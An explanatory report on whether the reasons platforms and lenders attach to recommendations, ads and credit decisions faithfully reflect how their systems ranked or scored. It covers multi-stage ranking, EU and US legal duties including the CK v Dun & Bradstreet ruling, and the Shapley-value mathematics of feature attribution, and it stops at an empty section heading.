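# Explanations attached to recommendations as evidence for users, auditors and regulators

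## What an explanation of a recommendation is and what it could prove

An explanation of a recommendation is a reason that an online service attaches to an item it has picked for someone, such as a film, a product, a post in a feed or an advertisement. The reason may be a short sentence ("because you watched..."), a list of weighted inputs or a paragraph from a language model. Lenders and employers attach similar reasons to the scores they give applicants. A recommender system is the software that selects and orders the items, usually by giving each one a numerical score. An item's rank is its place in that order.

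Users, auditors and courts may all want to treat the reason given for a recommendation as evidence of how the system behaved. It is evidence only if the factor it mentions helped produce the score or rank, and a reader cannot tell this from the wording. Checking it requires knowing how the system produces a rank, and a large service rarely does this in a single calculation.

### How an item reaches the screen

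A service with a large catalogue cannot run its best model on every item each time someone opens the app, so it narrows the choice in stages. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), from ByteDance's e-commerce recommendation team, describes the usual arrangement. A retrieval stage picks thousands of candidates from billions of items. A "pre-rank" model that needs little computation cuts these to hundreds, and a "fine-rank" model orders those using richer information about how the user and the item fit together. All this takes a few hundred milliseconds. Commercial choices enter at the retrieval stage, where ByteDance's main channel targets clicks and orders, while other channels promote discovery or advertising.

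Each stage has two parts, as Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UniRec*, explain for the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. One part predicts how the user will respond to an item. The other, the fusion rule, merges the predictions into a score. Their illustrative rule is

score = 1.5 × P(click) + 2.0 × P(like) + 3.0 × P(long view).

Suppose video A has predicted rates of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.05, and video B has 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20. A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.85, so the company's choice of weights puts B first even though the user is three times as likely to click on A. Kong and colleagues also kept this rule fixed for the ranking stage and tried many weightings for the pre-ranking stage on 10,000 requests. The pre-ranking weights that best reproduced the ranking stage's order differed from the ranking stage's own weights, because the two stages score different candidates and predict with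 different accuracy. An accurate explanation of one stage may therefore be wrong about the next, even where both use the same rule.

After scoring items, a service often re-ranks them for its own purposes, such as diversity, fairness and monetisation (*E2E-GRec*, 2025).

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its recommendation code, so outsiders can follow a single post through the system. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used the 2025 release to trace a reply by a "verified" user, scored for someone who does not follow that user. The system starts with some 1,700 candidate posts, drawn from about 35 sources. Fixed rules drop the reply if it is more than 48 hours old or the viewer has already seen it. A model predicts 15 kinds of engagement, and a weighted sum of these predictions gives a base score. The code then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer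 does not follow the account, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, leaving 0.5625 of the base score. Further filters, if X has switched them on, remove the reply if X's language model Grok has labelled it as spam, gore, adult or violent. Finally, the code mixes the surviving posts with advertisements and other modules.

An explanation that covered only the model's inputs would miss the cut to 0.5625, since the cut happens outside the model. Even Bekavac and Mayer could not establish its real size, because 0.75 is the default in the code and X can override it in production. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), X has since released code again, in January 2026, and published the ranking weights in August, with the weight on a predicted reply down from 13.5 to 5.0. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the January code still adjusts scores after the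 model has made its predictions, lowering them for authors who appear repeatedly and applying separate treatment to posts from accounts the viewer does not follow.

Advertisements add an auction. On Meta's platforms, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the rule as

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score,

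where the action rate is the estimated chance that the user does what the advertiser wants. Take invented numbers. Ad A has a bid of 4, an action rate of 0.02 and a quality score of 0.03, which makes 0.11. Ad B has 6, 0.01 and 0.03, which makes 0.09, so the user sees A. If B's bid rises to 9, B reaches 0.12 and wins, and nothing about the user has changed. Meta generally sets the bids itself, user by user, within the advertiser's budget, and does not report them. At LinkedIn the bid depends partly on how much budget remains, according to *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025).

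Explanations rarely cover the whole process behind a recommendation. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) divide the path of a Facebook ad into three processes: the platform infers attributes of its users, the advertiser selects an audience, and an auction matches ads to people. Facebook explained the inference and the audience selection but not the matching, whose outcome depends on every competing advertiser and every available user. Other recommendations may come with no explanation. In *Context-Aware Visualization for Explainable AI Recommendations in Social Media*, Alkhateeb and Solaiman (2025) found that X explained ads but not posts or suggested accounts, and that Instagram did not explain its short videos or suggested accounts.

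Some newer systems have fewer stages. OneRec, which *OneTrans-V2* discusses as an alternative, replaces the whole cascade with one model that generates the recommendations.

### The forms explanations take

Many explanations are post-hoc, meaning that they are generated after the output by a process that did not produce it. A post-hoc explanation may be right or wrong, and the methods vary widely in how they use the scoring model. Some may run it thousands of times, while others may never use it.

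A template is a fixed sentence with a gap, such as "because you watched ___", and a simple rule fills the gap. Andreou and colleagues recorded Facebook's version, which began "One reason you're seeing this ad is that" and continued with the advertiser's name and an attribute such as an interest. For a Facebook ad, the rule could look up the advertiser's targeting choices without any access to the auction. On a film service, it might insert the title that contributed most to the score, or just the last film the viewer watched in the same genre, and the viewer would read the same kind of sentence in both cases.

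Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs, called features. For a credit score, the result might be "income +40, missed payments −65". A separate program calculates these numbers by running the model on altered inputs or by measuring how the score responds to small changes, so it must have access to the score. The best-known family of methods, SHAP, estimates each feature's average contribution over all the orders in which features can be added. The result depends on the baseline, the reference input from which contributions are measured. Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, attribute recommendations to items in a user's history. They argue that an empty history makes a poor baseline because it resembles no realistic user and hides the effect of what the user has not chosen. Their method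 samples other users' histories instead. However, an attribution normally covers only the score from one model, before any later rule changes the order of the recommendations.

A similar-item reason ("similar to the boots you bought") can come from a lookup that finds the closest match to the recommended item in the user's history, without needing access to the recommendation score. A graph-path reason links user and item through known facts, such as that the user bought a camera and the recommended lens fits it. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) describes recommenders that reach an item by following such a path, which makes the path part of the calculation. A separate program can also search for a path after another model has chosen the lens, and in a dense enough graph it will nearly always find one.

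Counterfactual explanations state what would have changed the result, such as "without those two comedies in your history, this film would not be in your top ten". Generating one requires rerunning the system on altered inputs, or at least having a copy of the model that behaves the same way. This makes the statement unusually easy to check. Alkhateeb and Solaiman report two common complaints, that the method overlooks dependencies between features and that it can propose changes nobody can make, such as a different age or race.

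Access to the score varies most among explanations that a language model writes as free text. Many research systems learn to write reasons by imitating customer reviews. Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025), in *FIRE*, object that this confuses a customer's opinion with the system's reasoning, and they reprint outputs such as "the pool is nice" and, as the reason for a recommendation, "i 'm not a big fan of the store". In their own design, a scoring model predicts whether the user will like the item, SHAP picks out the features that contributed most to the prediction, and a language model then turns those features into a sentence. This ties the text to their model's score, but it would not tie it to the score of a different model that a platform runs. Most methods that use language models still give post-hoc explanations of systems whose workings are hidden, according to *From latent factors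 to language* (2025).

When a language model is itself the recommender, some developers present its written reasoning as the explanation. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a way to expose the decision process. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) notes that it is unclear what the correct explanation would be, and therefore what the text should be compared with. Even though the same model writes the text and scores the items, the text may not report what determined the choice.

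### Faithful, plausible and complete

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output. It is plausible if readers find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. It is complete if it includes every important cause.

An explanation can omit every factor that produced the recommendation. In an invented example, a shop's model scores each product as 0.7 × popularity + 0.3 × price fit. Popularity reflects this week's sales, price fit measures how close the price is to what the shopper usually spends, and both run from 0 to 1. A tent with a popularity of 0.8 and a price fit of 0.2 scores 0.62, while a camping stove with 0.7 for both scores 0.70. But the shop has too many tents in its warehouse, so a re-ranking rule multiplies the tent's score by 1.2, which raises it to 0.744 and puts the tent first. A language model, given the shopper's order history and the product page,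 then writes: "You love hiking, and this tent weighs under two kilos."

The formula doesn't take hiking into account, although the shopper does hike, the tent is light, and she may well find the explanation convincing. If her boots and maps were cookbooks at the same prices, the tent would still come first with the same 0.744. "This tent is selling well" would be faithful to the score, since popularity supplies 0.56 of the 0.62. But it wouldn't fully explain why the tent came first, because the stove would have won without the warehouse rule.

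The example is invented but plausible. In *Why didn't more people see it?*, Varasteh and Burke (2026) observe that explanations designed to persuade tend to cite features of the content "whether or not such features play a part in recommendation". They also trained a second model to predict how widely three recommenders would show each item. On the music data, popularity accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in exposure for two of the recommenders, while a track's energy and the absence of vocals contributed almost nothing. These are correlations across a whole user base, so they cannot show why a particular listener was recommended a particular song. But they suggest that "because you like energetic music" would often have been the wrong kind of reason to give for those systems' recommendations.

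Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires changing the inputs it cites and checking whether the recommendation changes. In an example from Barkan and colleagues, a system recommends *The Lion King* to a user. When they mask the items in the user's history that their method identifies as responsible, the film's rank drops sharply. Andreou and colleagues could define errors more finely for ad explanations because the advertiser's settings are recorded. An explanation is incorrect if it asserts an attribute that the advertiser did not use. It is misleading if everything it asserts is right but it also says that an attribute the advertiser never chose "may" have applied.

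### What the reason is for

How much this matters depends on the explanation's purpose. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) lists seven aims, taken from Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff: transparency, scrutability, trust, effectiveness, efficiency, persuasiveness and satisfaction. These aims can conflict. For example, an honest account of a system may reduce users' trust by revealing behaviour they dislike.

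An explanation only has to be plausible to persuade people. Chen and colleagues write that a persuasive explanation need not reflect the model honestly and may have to stress whatever features promote sales. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) notes that explanations can persuade people even when they are not factual.

An explanation meant to help someone choose must also be true about the item and the person's needs, but it need not be true about the model. The sentence about the tent would serve a hiker well. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) uses "user-side faithfulness" to mean a match between the generated reason and the reasons consumers report. This property is useful but easy to mistake for faithfulness to the system, even though an explanation can have one without the other.

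Someone who wants to challenge a result, such as a refused loan applicant, needs an explanation that is faithful to the system. It must identify the inputs that affected the result precisely enough for the applicant to spot a wrong one, and ideally show whether correcting it would change the decision. Attributing the score to its inputs is not enough for that if the lender's cut-off or a separate rule determined the decision.

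Proving compliance with a law demands the most of an explanation. Andreou and colleagues point out that checking an ad for discrimination might require a complete list of the targeting attributes, which would overwhelm a user who was merely curious. Even a complete explanation for one person would not be enough, because discrimination is a pattern across many people. An auditor needs results for whole groups, from every stage that affects the outcome, and a way to compare the stated reasons with the system's records.

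No single type of evidence answers all these questions. Legal texts and court rulings establish what reasons a service must give people, but not whether those reasons are accurate. Mathematics can establish what attribution numbers mean and which conclusions they cannot support for any model. Experiments that remove the cited features test faithfulness directly, but only someone who can run the model can do them. For reasons in free text, researchers can change an input and see whether the text mentions it when the answer changes. On live platforms, outsiders can control little more than an ad's targeting or a test account's behaviour, which they compare with the reason the platform displays. Studies of readers measure an explanation's plausibility and its effect on decisions, but cannot establish its faithfulness. Published audit reports show whether anyone with inside access has checked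 the explanations.

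## Legal duties to explain rankings, ads and scores

A law can require a company to describe how its system works in general, or to give the reason for one particular result. If a shop listed a tent first because its warehouse was full, it could describe its system by saying "We rank products by popularity, price and stock levels", or explain the result by saying "This tent came first because we have too many of them". The general description could be accurate and still leave the shopper unable to tell why she saw the tent.

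The table shows what the main EU and US rules require.

| Duty | Who receives the explanation | What it must contain | System or single result | Must it match what the system did? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Anyone who reads the platform's terms and conditions | Main parameters and the reasons for their relative importance | System | Yes, but only in general |
| Digital Services Act, Article 26 | The person who sees an ad | Main parameters used to determine who sees it | Single result | Yes, for the main parameters |
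| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A person who asks about an automated decision | Procedure and principles applied to their data | Single result | Yes, according to the EU's Court of Justice |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person who asks about a decision based on certain high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Single result | Not expressly |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | An applicant refused credit | Specific principal reasons | Single result | Yes, expressly |

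### Feeds and ads

The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, is the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 27 requires a platform with a recommender system to set out the system's "main parameters" in its terms and conditions, in plain language. The parameters must explain why the platform suggests certain information to a user, and include at least the "most significant" criteria for determining the suggestions and the reasons for their relative importance. The platform must also describe any options users have for changing the parameters.

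All users get the same text, and it need not include weights or formulas. A platform might write that it ranks posts mainly by how likely the user is to respond, because responses are a sign of interest. That could be true of the system but explain little about any one post. If X's terms listed "whether you follow the author" among the criteria, they would be correct, but a viewer could not tell from them whether following the author had decided a particular post's position.

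Even so, the description has to be accurate. A platform would be in breach if it named users' interests as the most significant criterion when expected advertising revenue mostly determined the order. But Article 27 does not define "main" numerically or specify which stage of a multi-stage system the description must cover. The company makes both judgements first, and users have no practical way to test them. Under Article 37, independent auditors must check the largest platforms' compliance every year.

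Article 27 applies to services that store content for their users and spread it to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces with outside sellers. It does not cover film services with licensed catalogues, shops that sell only their own stock, or platforms run by small companies.

For each ad, Article 26 requires the platform to show each person who sees it, in real time, that it is an ad, on whose behalf it appears and who paid for it, if that was someone else. The platform must also give "meaningful information", directly accessible from the ad, about the main parameters used to determine who sees it and, where possible, how to change them.

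The word "used" means that a platform cannot cite an invented parameter, but it is less clear how much of the process the information must cover. Suppose an advertiser asks for women aged 25 to 40, and the platform's auction then favours those most likely to click. "The advertiser wanted to reach women aged 25 to 40" is true, but it does not explain why the ad reached one woman in that group and not another. The phrase "determine the recipient" seems broad enough to include the auction. A platform could reply that the advertiser's choices are the main parameters and that the article requires no more.

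Article 39 also requires very large platforms to keep a public archive of ads. The archive records whether an ad was meant for particular groups and the main parameters used to include or exclude them. Researchers can compare this record with the reason a user was given for seeing the ad, although the platform supplies both.

The DSA requires individual reasons for only one type of ranking decision. Under Article 17, a service that demotes a post because it considers the post illegal or against its terms must tell the person who posted it and state the facts it relied on. X would not have to give such a statement to someone whose reply scored lower only because it was a reply.

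### Automated decisions about a person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people stronger rights over a narrower set of outcomes. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. When such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". A film recommendation rarely has effects this serious, so viewers cannot normally use these rights to find out why they got one.

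The same phrase appears in Articles 13 and 14, which govern what companies must tell people when they collect data, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. No decision has been made at that point, so the information can only be general. Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 15 required more. The GDPR mentions an "explanation of the decision" only in recital 71, part of its non-binding preamble. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes readings that ranged from a very limited "right to be informed" to a full "right to explanation".

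The company that calculates a score is often not the one that acts on it. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau Schufa, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. A credit bureau can therefore owe an explanation even when a bank or phone company was the one that refused the customer.

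### CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled on what such an explanation must contain. An Austrian customer, identified in court papers as CK, had wanted to conclude or extend a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator refused because the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her automatically and found her not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that it did not have to tell her more because of a trade secret.

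According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and stated that it had "given equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this did not enable her to understand how the company had reached the score. The decision became final, but Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing further. CK asked the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, to act, but it refused, saying the company had already met its obligation. She then took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court.

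That court appointed an expert to determine what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose. The expert required at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also said the company should give CK a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information.

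The court wanted verification because it saw clear indications that the information CK had received was untrue. That information, including the score, showed that she had very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had led to her being regarded as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The court reasoned that the right of access would be useless if people could not check what a company told them, because any company could give incorrect information. It asked the CJEU whether an explanation must be detailed enough for the person to establish whether the decision was based on it.

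The CJEU confirmed that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain that result, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from this duty. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step satisfies the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

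The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so a merely plausible explanation would not meet it. Completeness is harder to assess because the judgment refers to "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles but also requires brevity, which leaves the company to choose what to omit.

The Court also suggested, but did not require, one form an explanation could take. For profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. An invented example is "If you had lived at your current address for three years instead of one, your assessment would have been positive." Such a sentence does not reveal the formula. It may also be incomplete, since a different occupation or a longer payment history might have reversed the result too, and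 the company would decide which to mention.

The CJEU left open whether the information CK had received was false and considered two possibilities. If Dun & Bradstreet had not given her the profile it made for the phone operator, she could obtain it through her right of access. If the "actual" profiling had produced a different result from the one she received, the company had to explain the difference and how it had obtained the actual result. An accurate explanation of the favourable score would not be enough if the operator had acted on a different one.

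The CJEU gave CK less help with verification. It combined the question about checking accuracy with two others and treated all three as a question about what the company must explain. It did not adopt the expert's list or require the company to disclose other people's scores. It noted that another part of Article 15 lets people check whether their personal data are correct. But correct data do not prove that the company used them as it describes.

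A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests in each case and can release all or part of it. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit this. The Vienna court had also asked whether it should use such confidential disclosure to check that the explanation was accurate, but the CJEU's answer covers only the balancing of interests. A court that held the formula and CK's data could nevertheless recalculate her score and compare it with what she had been told, which is a stronger test than any she could run herself.

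The CJEU interprets EU law but left the dispute itself for the Vienna court to decide (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The Vienna court does not appear to have published a further decision by late 2026, so it is still unclear what explanation CK finally received and why the two results differed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a ruling for 21 October 2026 in four similar cases, on whether and how far Schufa must explain the origin of people's scores, according to Janal (2026) in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*.

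### Decisions that a person takes with an AI system's help

If a recruiter reads an automated score and then rejects a candidate, the decision may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR because it is not solely automated. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to cover such cases. The person affected can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

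The official text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page covers only systems on the Act's Annex III list of high-risk uses, other than those in critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes recruitment tools and systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, but not ordinary social media feeds or product recommendations.

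Article 86 has no equivalent of "actually applied". BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer federation, argues that the CJEU's reasoning also applies to Article 86, because both laws concern a right to explanation and use the word "meaningful". That reading is reasonable, but the article would still allow uninformative answers. For example, "The recruiter considered an automated score alongside your CV" truthfully describes the system's role but gives no reason for the score. BEUC wants EU guidelines to require explanations to contain enough information for people to recognise a breach and complain about it.

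The right in Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law already provides it, so it does not apply if the GDPR entitles someone to an explanation. A commentary from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc expects the article to have limited practical effect for this reason. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive further narrows its role in consumer lending. The directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, lets borrowers ask for an explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment, including the logic involved. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* describes the GDPR as an important guide to what that explanation must contain, but acknowledges that not everyone agrees.

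Formally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "digital omnibus" of July 2026, postponed many of the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so it does not affect Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the omnibus left the Act's general starting date unchanged except for provisions with their own dates.

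It is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right yet. Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions, so a lender could argue that its system is not yet legally a "high-risk AI system". An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, and that legislators would have named Article 86 among the postponed provisions if they had wanted to delay it.

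Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems introduced before the postponed rules take effect only if the systems' design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would let a lender that keeps its existing credit model avoid Article 86 even after December 2027. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

### Refused credit in the United States

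For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders that refuse an application to tell the applicant either the specific reasons or that they have a right to request them. The duty also covers other "adverse actions", such as closing an account, but not feeds or ads. It applies to the lender even when another company built the scoring model.

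Regulation B requires a lender to give its principal reasons for denying credit. The lender cannot merely say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The official commentary adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender used a scoring system, it may cite only factors that the system scored, and it must include every principal reason, even one the applicant would find odd. The commentary gives the age of the applicant's car as an example.

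This is the most explicit faithfulness requirement of the five, but the reasons can be very short. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short or how many more years would have been enough. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is also unlikely to help. A notice can therefore comply without telling the applicant what to change.

The law also does not prescribe one way to identify the principal reasons. Under the commentary, a lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant has 40 points for payment history and 20 for length of credit history. People who just passed average 50 and 35, so the applicant's larger shortfall is in length of credit history. All applicants average 60 and 30, so by that comparison the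 larger shortfall is in payment history. The lender could truthfully put either factor first, depending on which average it used.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also stated that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender that relies on them must be able to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible for some models.

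The second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), concerned the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms. A lender may not tick the nearest item if the real reason is missing from the list. For instance, if an algorithm refused someone credit because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason.

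The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, in a mass withdrawal of 67 documents. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency's position is that even lawful guidance should return only if it is necessary and would reduce the burden of compliance. The withdrawal did not repeal the Act, Regulation B or the official commentary, so the reasons must still describe the factors the lender actually scored. But applicants can no longer cite the agency's specific warning to lenders about post-hoc methods as current policy. An applicant can still sue over a false reason, but would probably need the lender's model and records to prove that it was false.

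## What mathematics says about dividing a score among its inputs

An applicant who obtained a lender's model and records could recalculate her score, but she would still have to work out which inputs were mainly responsible for it. This is easy when the model just adds up points. It is harder when the effect of one input depends on the others, because there may be several reasonable ways to divide the score. SHAP and related methods divide it using a formula from game theory. The formula is sound, but whoever applies it must first make choices that can change which input comes out as the main reason.

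### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. Feature attribution treats the model's inputs as the players and its output as the payoff. If there are n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S.

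The value function, v(S), is the model's output when the features in S have their real values and the others are "absent". The second bracket is the change in output from adding feature i to S. The first bracket weights that change by the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when features are added one at a time in random order. This happens in |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! of the n! possible orders. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output from adding it, taken over all orders.

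Merrick and Taly (2019) give a simple example in *The Explanation Game*. A removals company's model gives an applicant a score of 1 if he is both male and a good lifter, and 0 otherwise. In their invented data, 90 per cent of applicants are men and half of all applicants are good lifters, all of them men, so the average score is 0.5. A man who lifts well scores 1, which leaves the 0.5 above the average to divide between his sex and his lifting.

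Suppose an absent feature takes its value from a random applicant. Adding the man's sex first leaves the expected score at 0.5, because half of all applicants lift well, and adding his lifting then contributes 0.5. Adding his lifting first raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.9, because nine in ten applicants are men, and adding his sex then contributes the remaining 0.1. Averaged over the two orders, sex contributes 0.05 and lifting contributes 0.45.

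The Shapley value is the only way of dividing v that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its output with every feature absent.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set of other features get equal shares.
- Dummy: a feature that never makes any difference gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

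This uniqueness, the usual argument for SHAP, holds only for a given v. The removals model uses sex and lifting in exactly the same way, yet lifting gets nine times as much credit because good lifters are rarer than men in the data that v uses for absent features. This is consistent with the symmetry axiom, which applies to v rather than to the model. Merrick and Taly compared four published Shapley methods on this applicant, and the share credited to his sex ranged from 0.028 to 0.375. The calculations were exact, so the differences came entirely from the choice of v.

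The number of feature sets doubles with every extra feature, and a model with 46 features has about 70 trillion. Software therefore usually estimates the average from a random sample, which adds sampling error. Merrick and Taly criticise existing methods for not reporting how uncertain these estimates are, and show how to add confidence intervals.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

A scoring model normally needs a value for every input, so an attribution method has to fill in the absent ones. It may use zeros, the average of the data, or values taken from other people. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these choices and conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation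 of 1 would mean that both explanations put the features in the same order.

The choice of baseline can make a serious bias look minor. Suppose the removals company's model ignores lifting and recommends every man and no woman. If nine in ten applicants are men, a man scores 1 and the average applicant scores 0.9. His sex gets a share of 0.1, although it decided the outcome. If the baseline treats men and women as equally common, the share rises to 0.5. An auditor who read 0.1 as a slight influence would miss that the model rejects every woman.

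Another choice is whether the present features should affect how the method fills in the absent ones. Take a model with two inputs, x1 and x2, that outputs x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and both have an average of 0. The method has to explain the output for the input (1, 1).

Interventional Shapley values fill in an absent feature at random from the whole dataset, while conditional Shapley values fill it in only from cases that match the present features. When x2 = 1 is present and x1 is absent, the interventional method uses the overall average of x1, which is 0, and the conditional method uses the average of x1 among cases where x2 is 1, which is 1.

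| Features present | v, interventional | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional column, x1 adds 1 in either order and x2 adds nothing, so the Shapley values are (1, 0). In the conditional column, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so the values are (0.5, 0.5).

Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Interventional values show which inputs the model's formula uses. Changing x2 while keeping x1 fixed would not affect the output, so x2 gets zero. Conditional values show how much knowing each input helps predict the output. Someone who knew only x2 could predict the output perfectly, so x2 gets as much credit as x1. Sarpong and Commey note that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent, which is rarely true of income, age and address.

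*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar example, with an imperfect copy, to argue that conditional values can mislead when features are highly correlated. Merrick and Taly show how this could affect a discrimination audit. For the model that recommends every man, conditional values give 0.05 each to sex and lifting, so the model appears to rely on both equally even though it does not use lifting.

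*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that conditional values can reveal hidden dependencies by spreading credit among correlated features. For instance, a lender's model might use postcode but not ethnicity. Interventional values would give ethnicity zero credit even if postcode almost perfectly predicted it, whereas conditional values could expose the connection if the auditor had data on ethnicity.

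Interventional values also depend on how the model treats combinations that never occur, such as x1 = 0 with x2 = 1. Consider the model 11x1 − 10x2. Because x2 always equals x1, this model always returns x1, and nobody could distinguish it from the original model by observing real cases. Its conditional values at (1, 1) are still 0.5 and 0.5, but its interventional values are 11 and −10. These interventional values describe the formula accurately but would confuse an applicant.

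*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends choosing between interventional and conditional values according to the purpose. In its loan example, interventional values better showed applicants how to change the model's prediction. In a biological example, where the aim was to discover real relationships in the data, conditional values identified more of the true features from a model that used few inputs.

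The legal duties to explain decisions resemble the loan example. Under Regulation B, a lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors the system scored. Conditional values can attribute part of the score to a factor the system never used, so interventional values are the safer basis for a credit notice. The CJEU's phrase "procedure and principles actually applied" seems to favour interventional values too, though the judgment does not discuss attribution methods.

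### A score and a rank

Even a correct attribution of an item's score can give the wrong reason for its rank. Suppose a marketplace uses the formula

score = 0.6 × relevance + 0.4 × seller payment,

with both inputs running from 0 to 1. The baseline is a product with a relevance of 0.5 and a payment of 0.4.

| | Relevance | Seller payment | Score | Credit to relevance | Credit to payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
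| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.46 | – | – |
| Item A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Item B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.24 | −0.04 |

Because the formula is a sum, each feature contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which features are added. The Shapley value of A's relevance is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.24, which is most of the 0.28 by which A's score exceeds the baseline. The explanation "This product scored well mainly because it is relevant" is therefore true.

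But B is just as relevant, and the gap of 0.08 between them comes entirely from the difference in what the sellers paid. Telling a shopper "We put this product first because it is relevant" would therefore be misleading, since relevance contributes to the product's score but doesn't explain why it ranks above B.

Explaining a score is different from explaining a rank, because a rank also depends on the competing items. If B's seller raised its payment to 0.6, B would score 0.78 and overtake A, even though A's score and the attribution of that score would not change.

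Hu, Chau and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values*, make the same distinction for comparisons between two items. They argue that applying SHAP to each item's score explains the scores but not the preference. Treating the two items' features as one long list does not work well either, because each feature then gets two values, which can change with the items' order. Their method, Pref-SHAP, removes the same feature from both items at once. It can also explain preferences that no set of scores could produce, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

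### Attribution for a whole list

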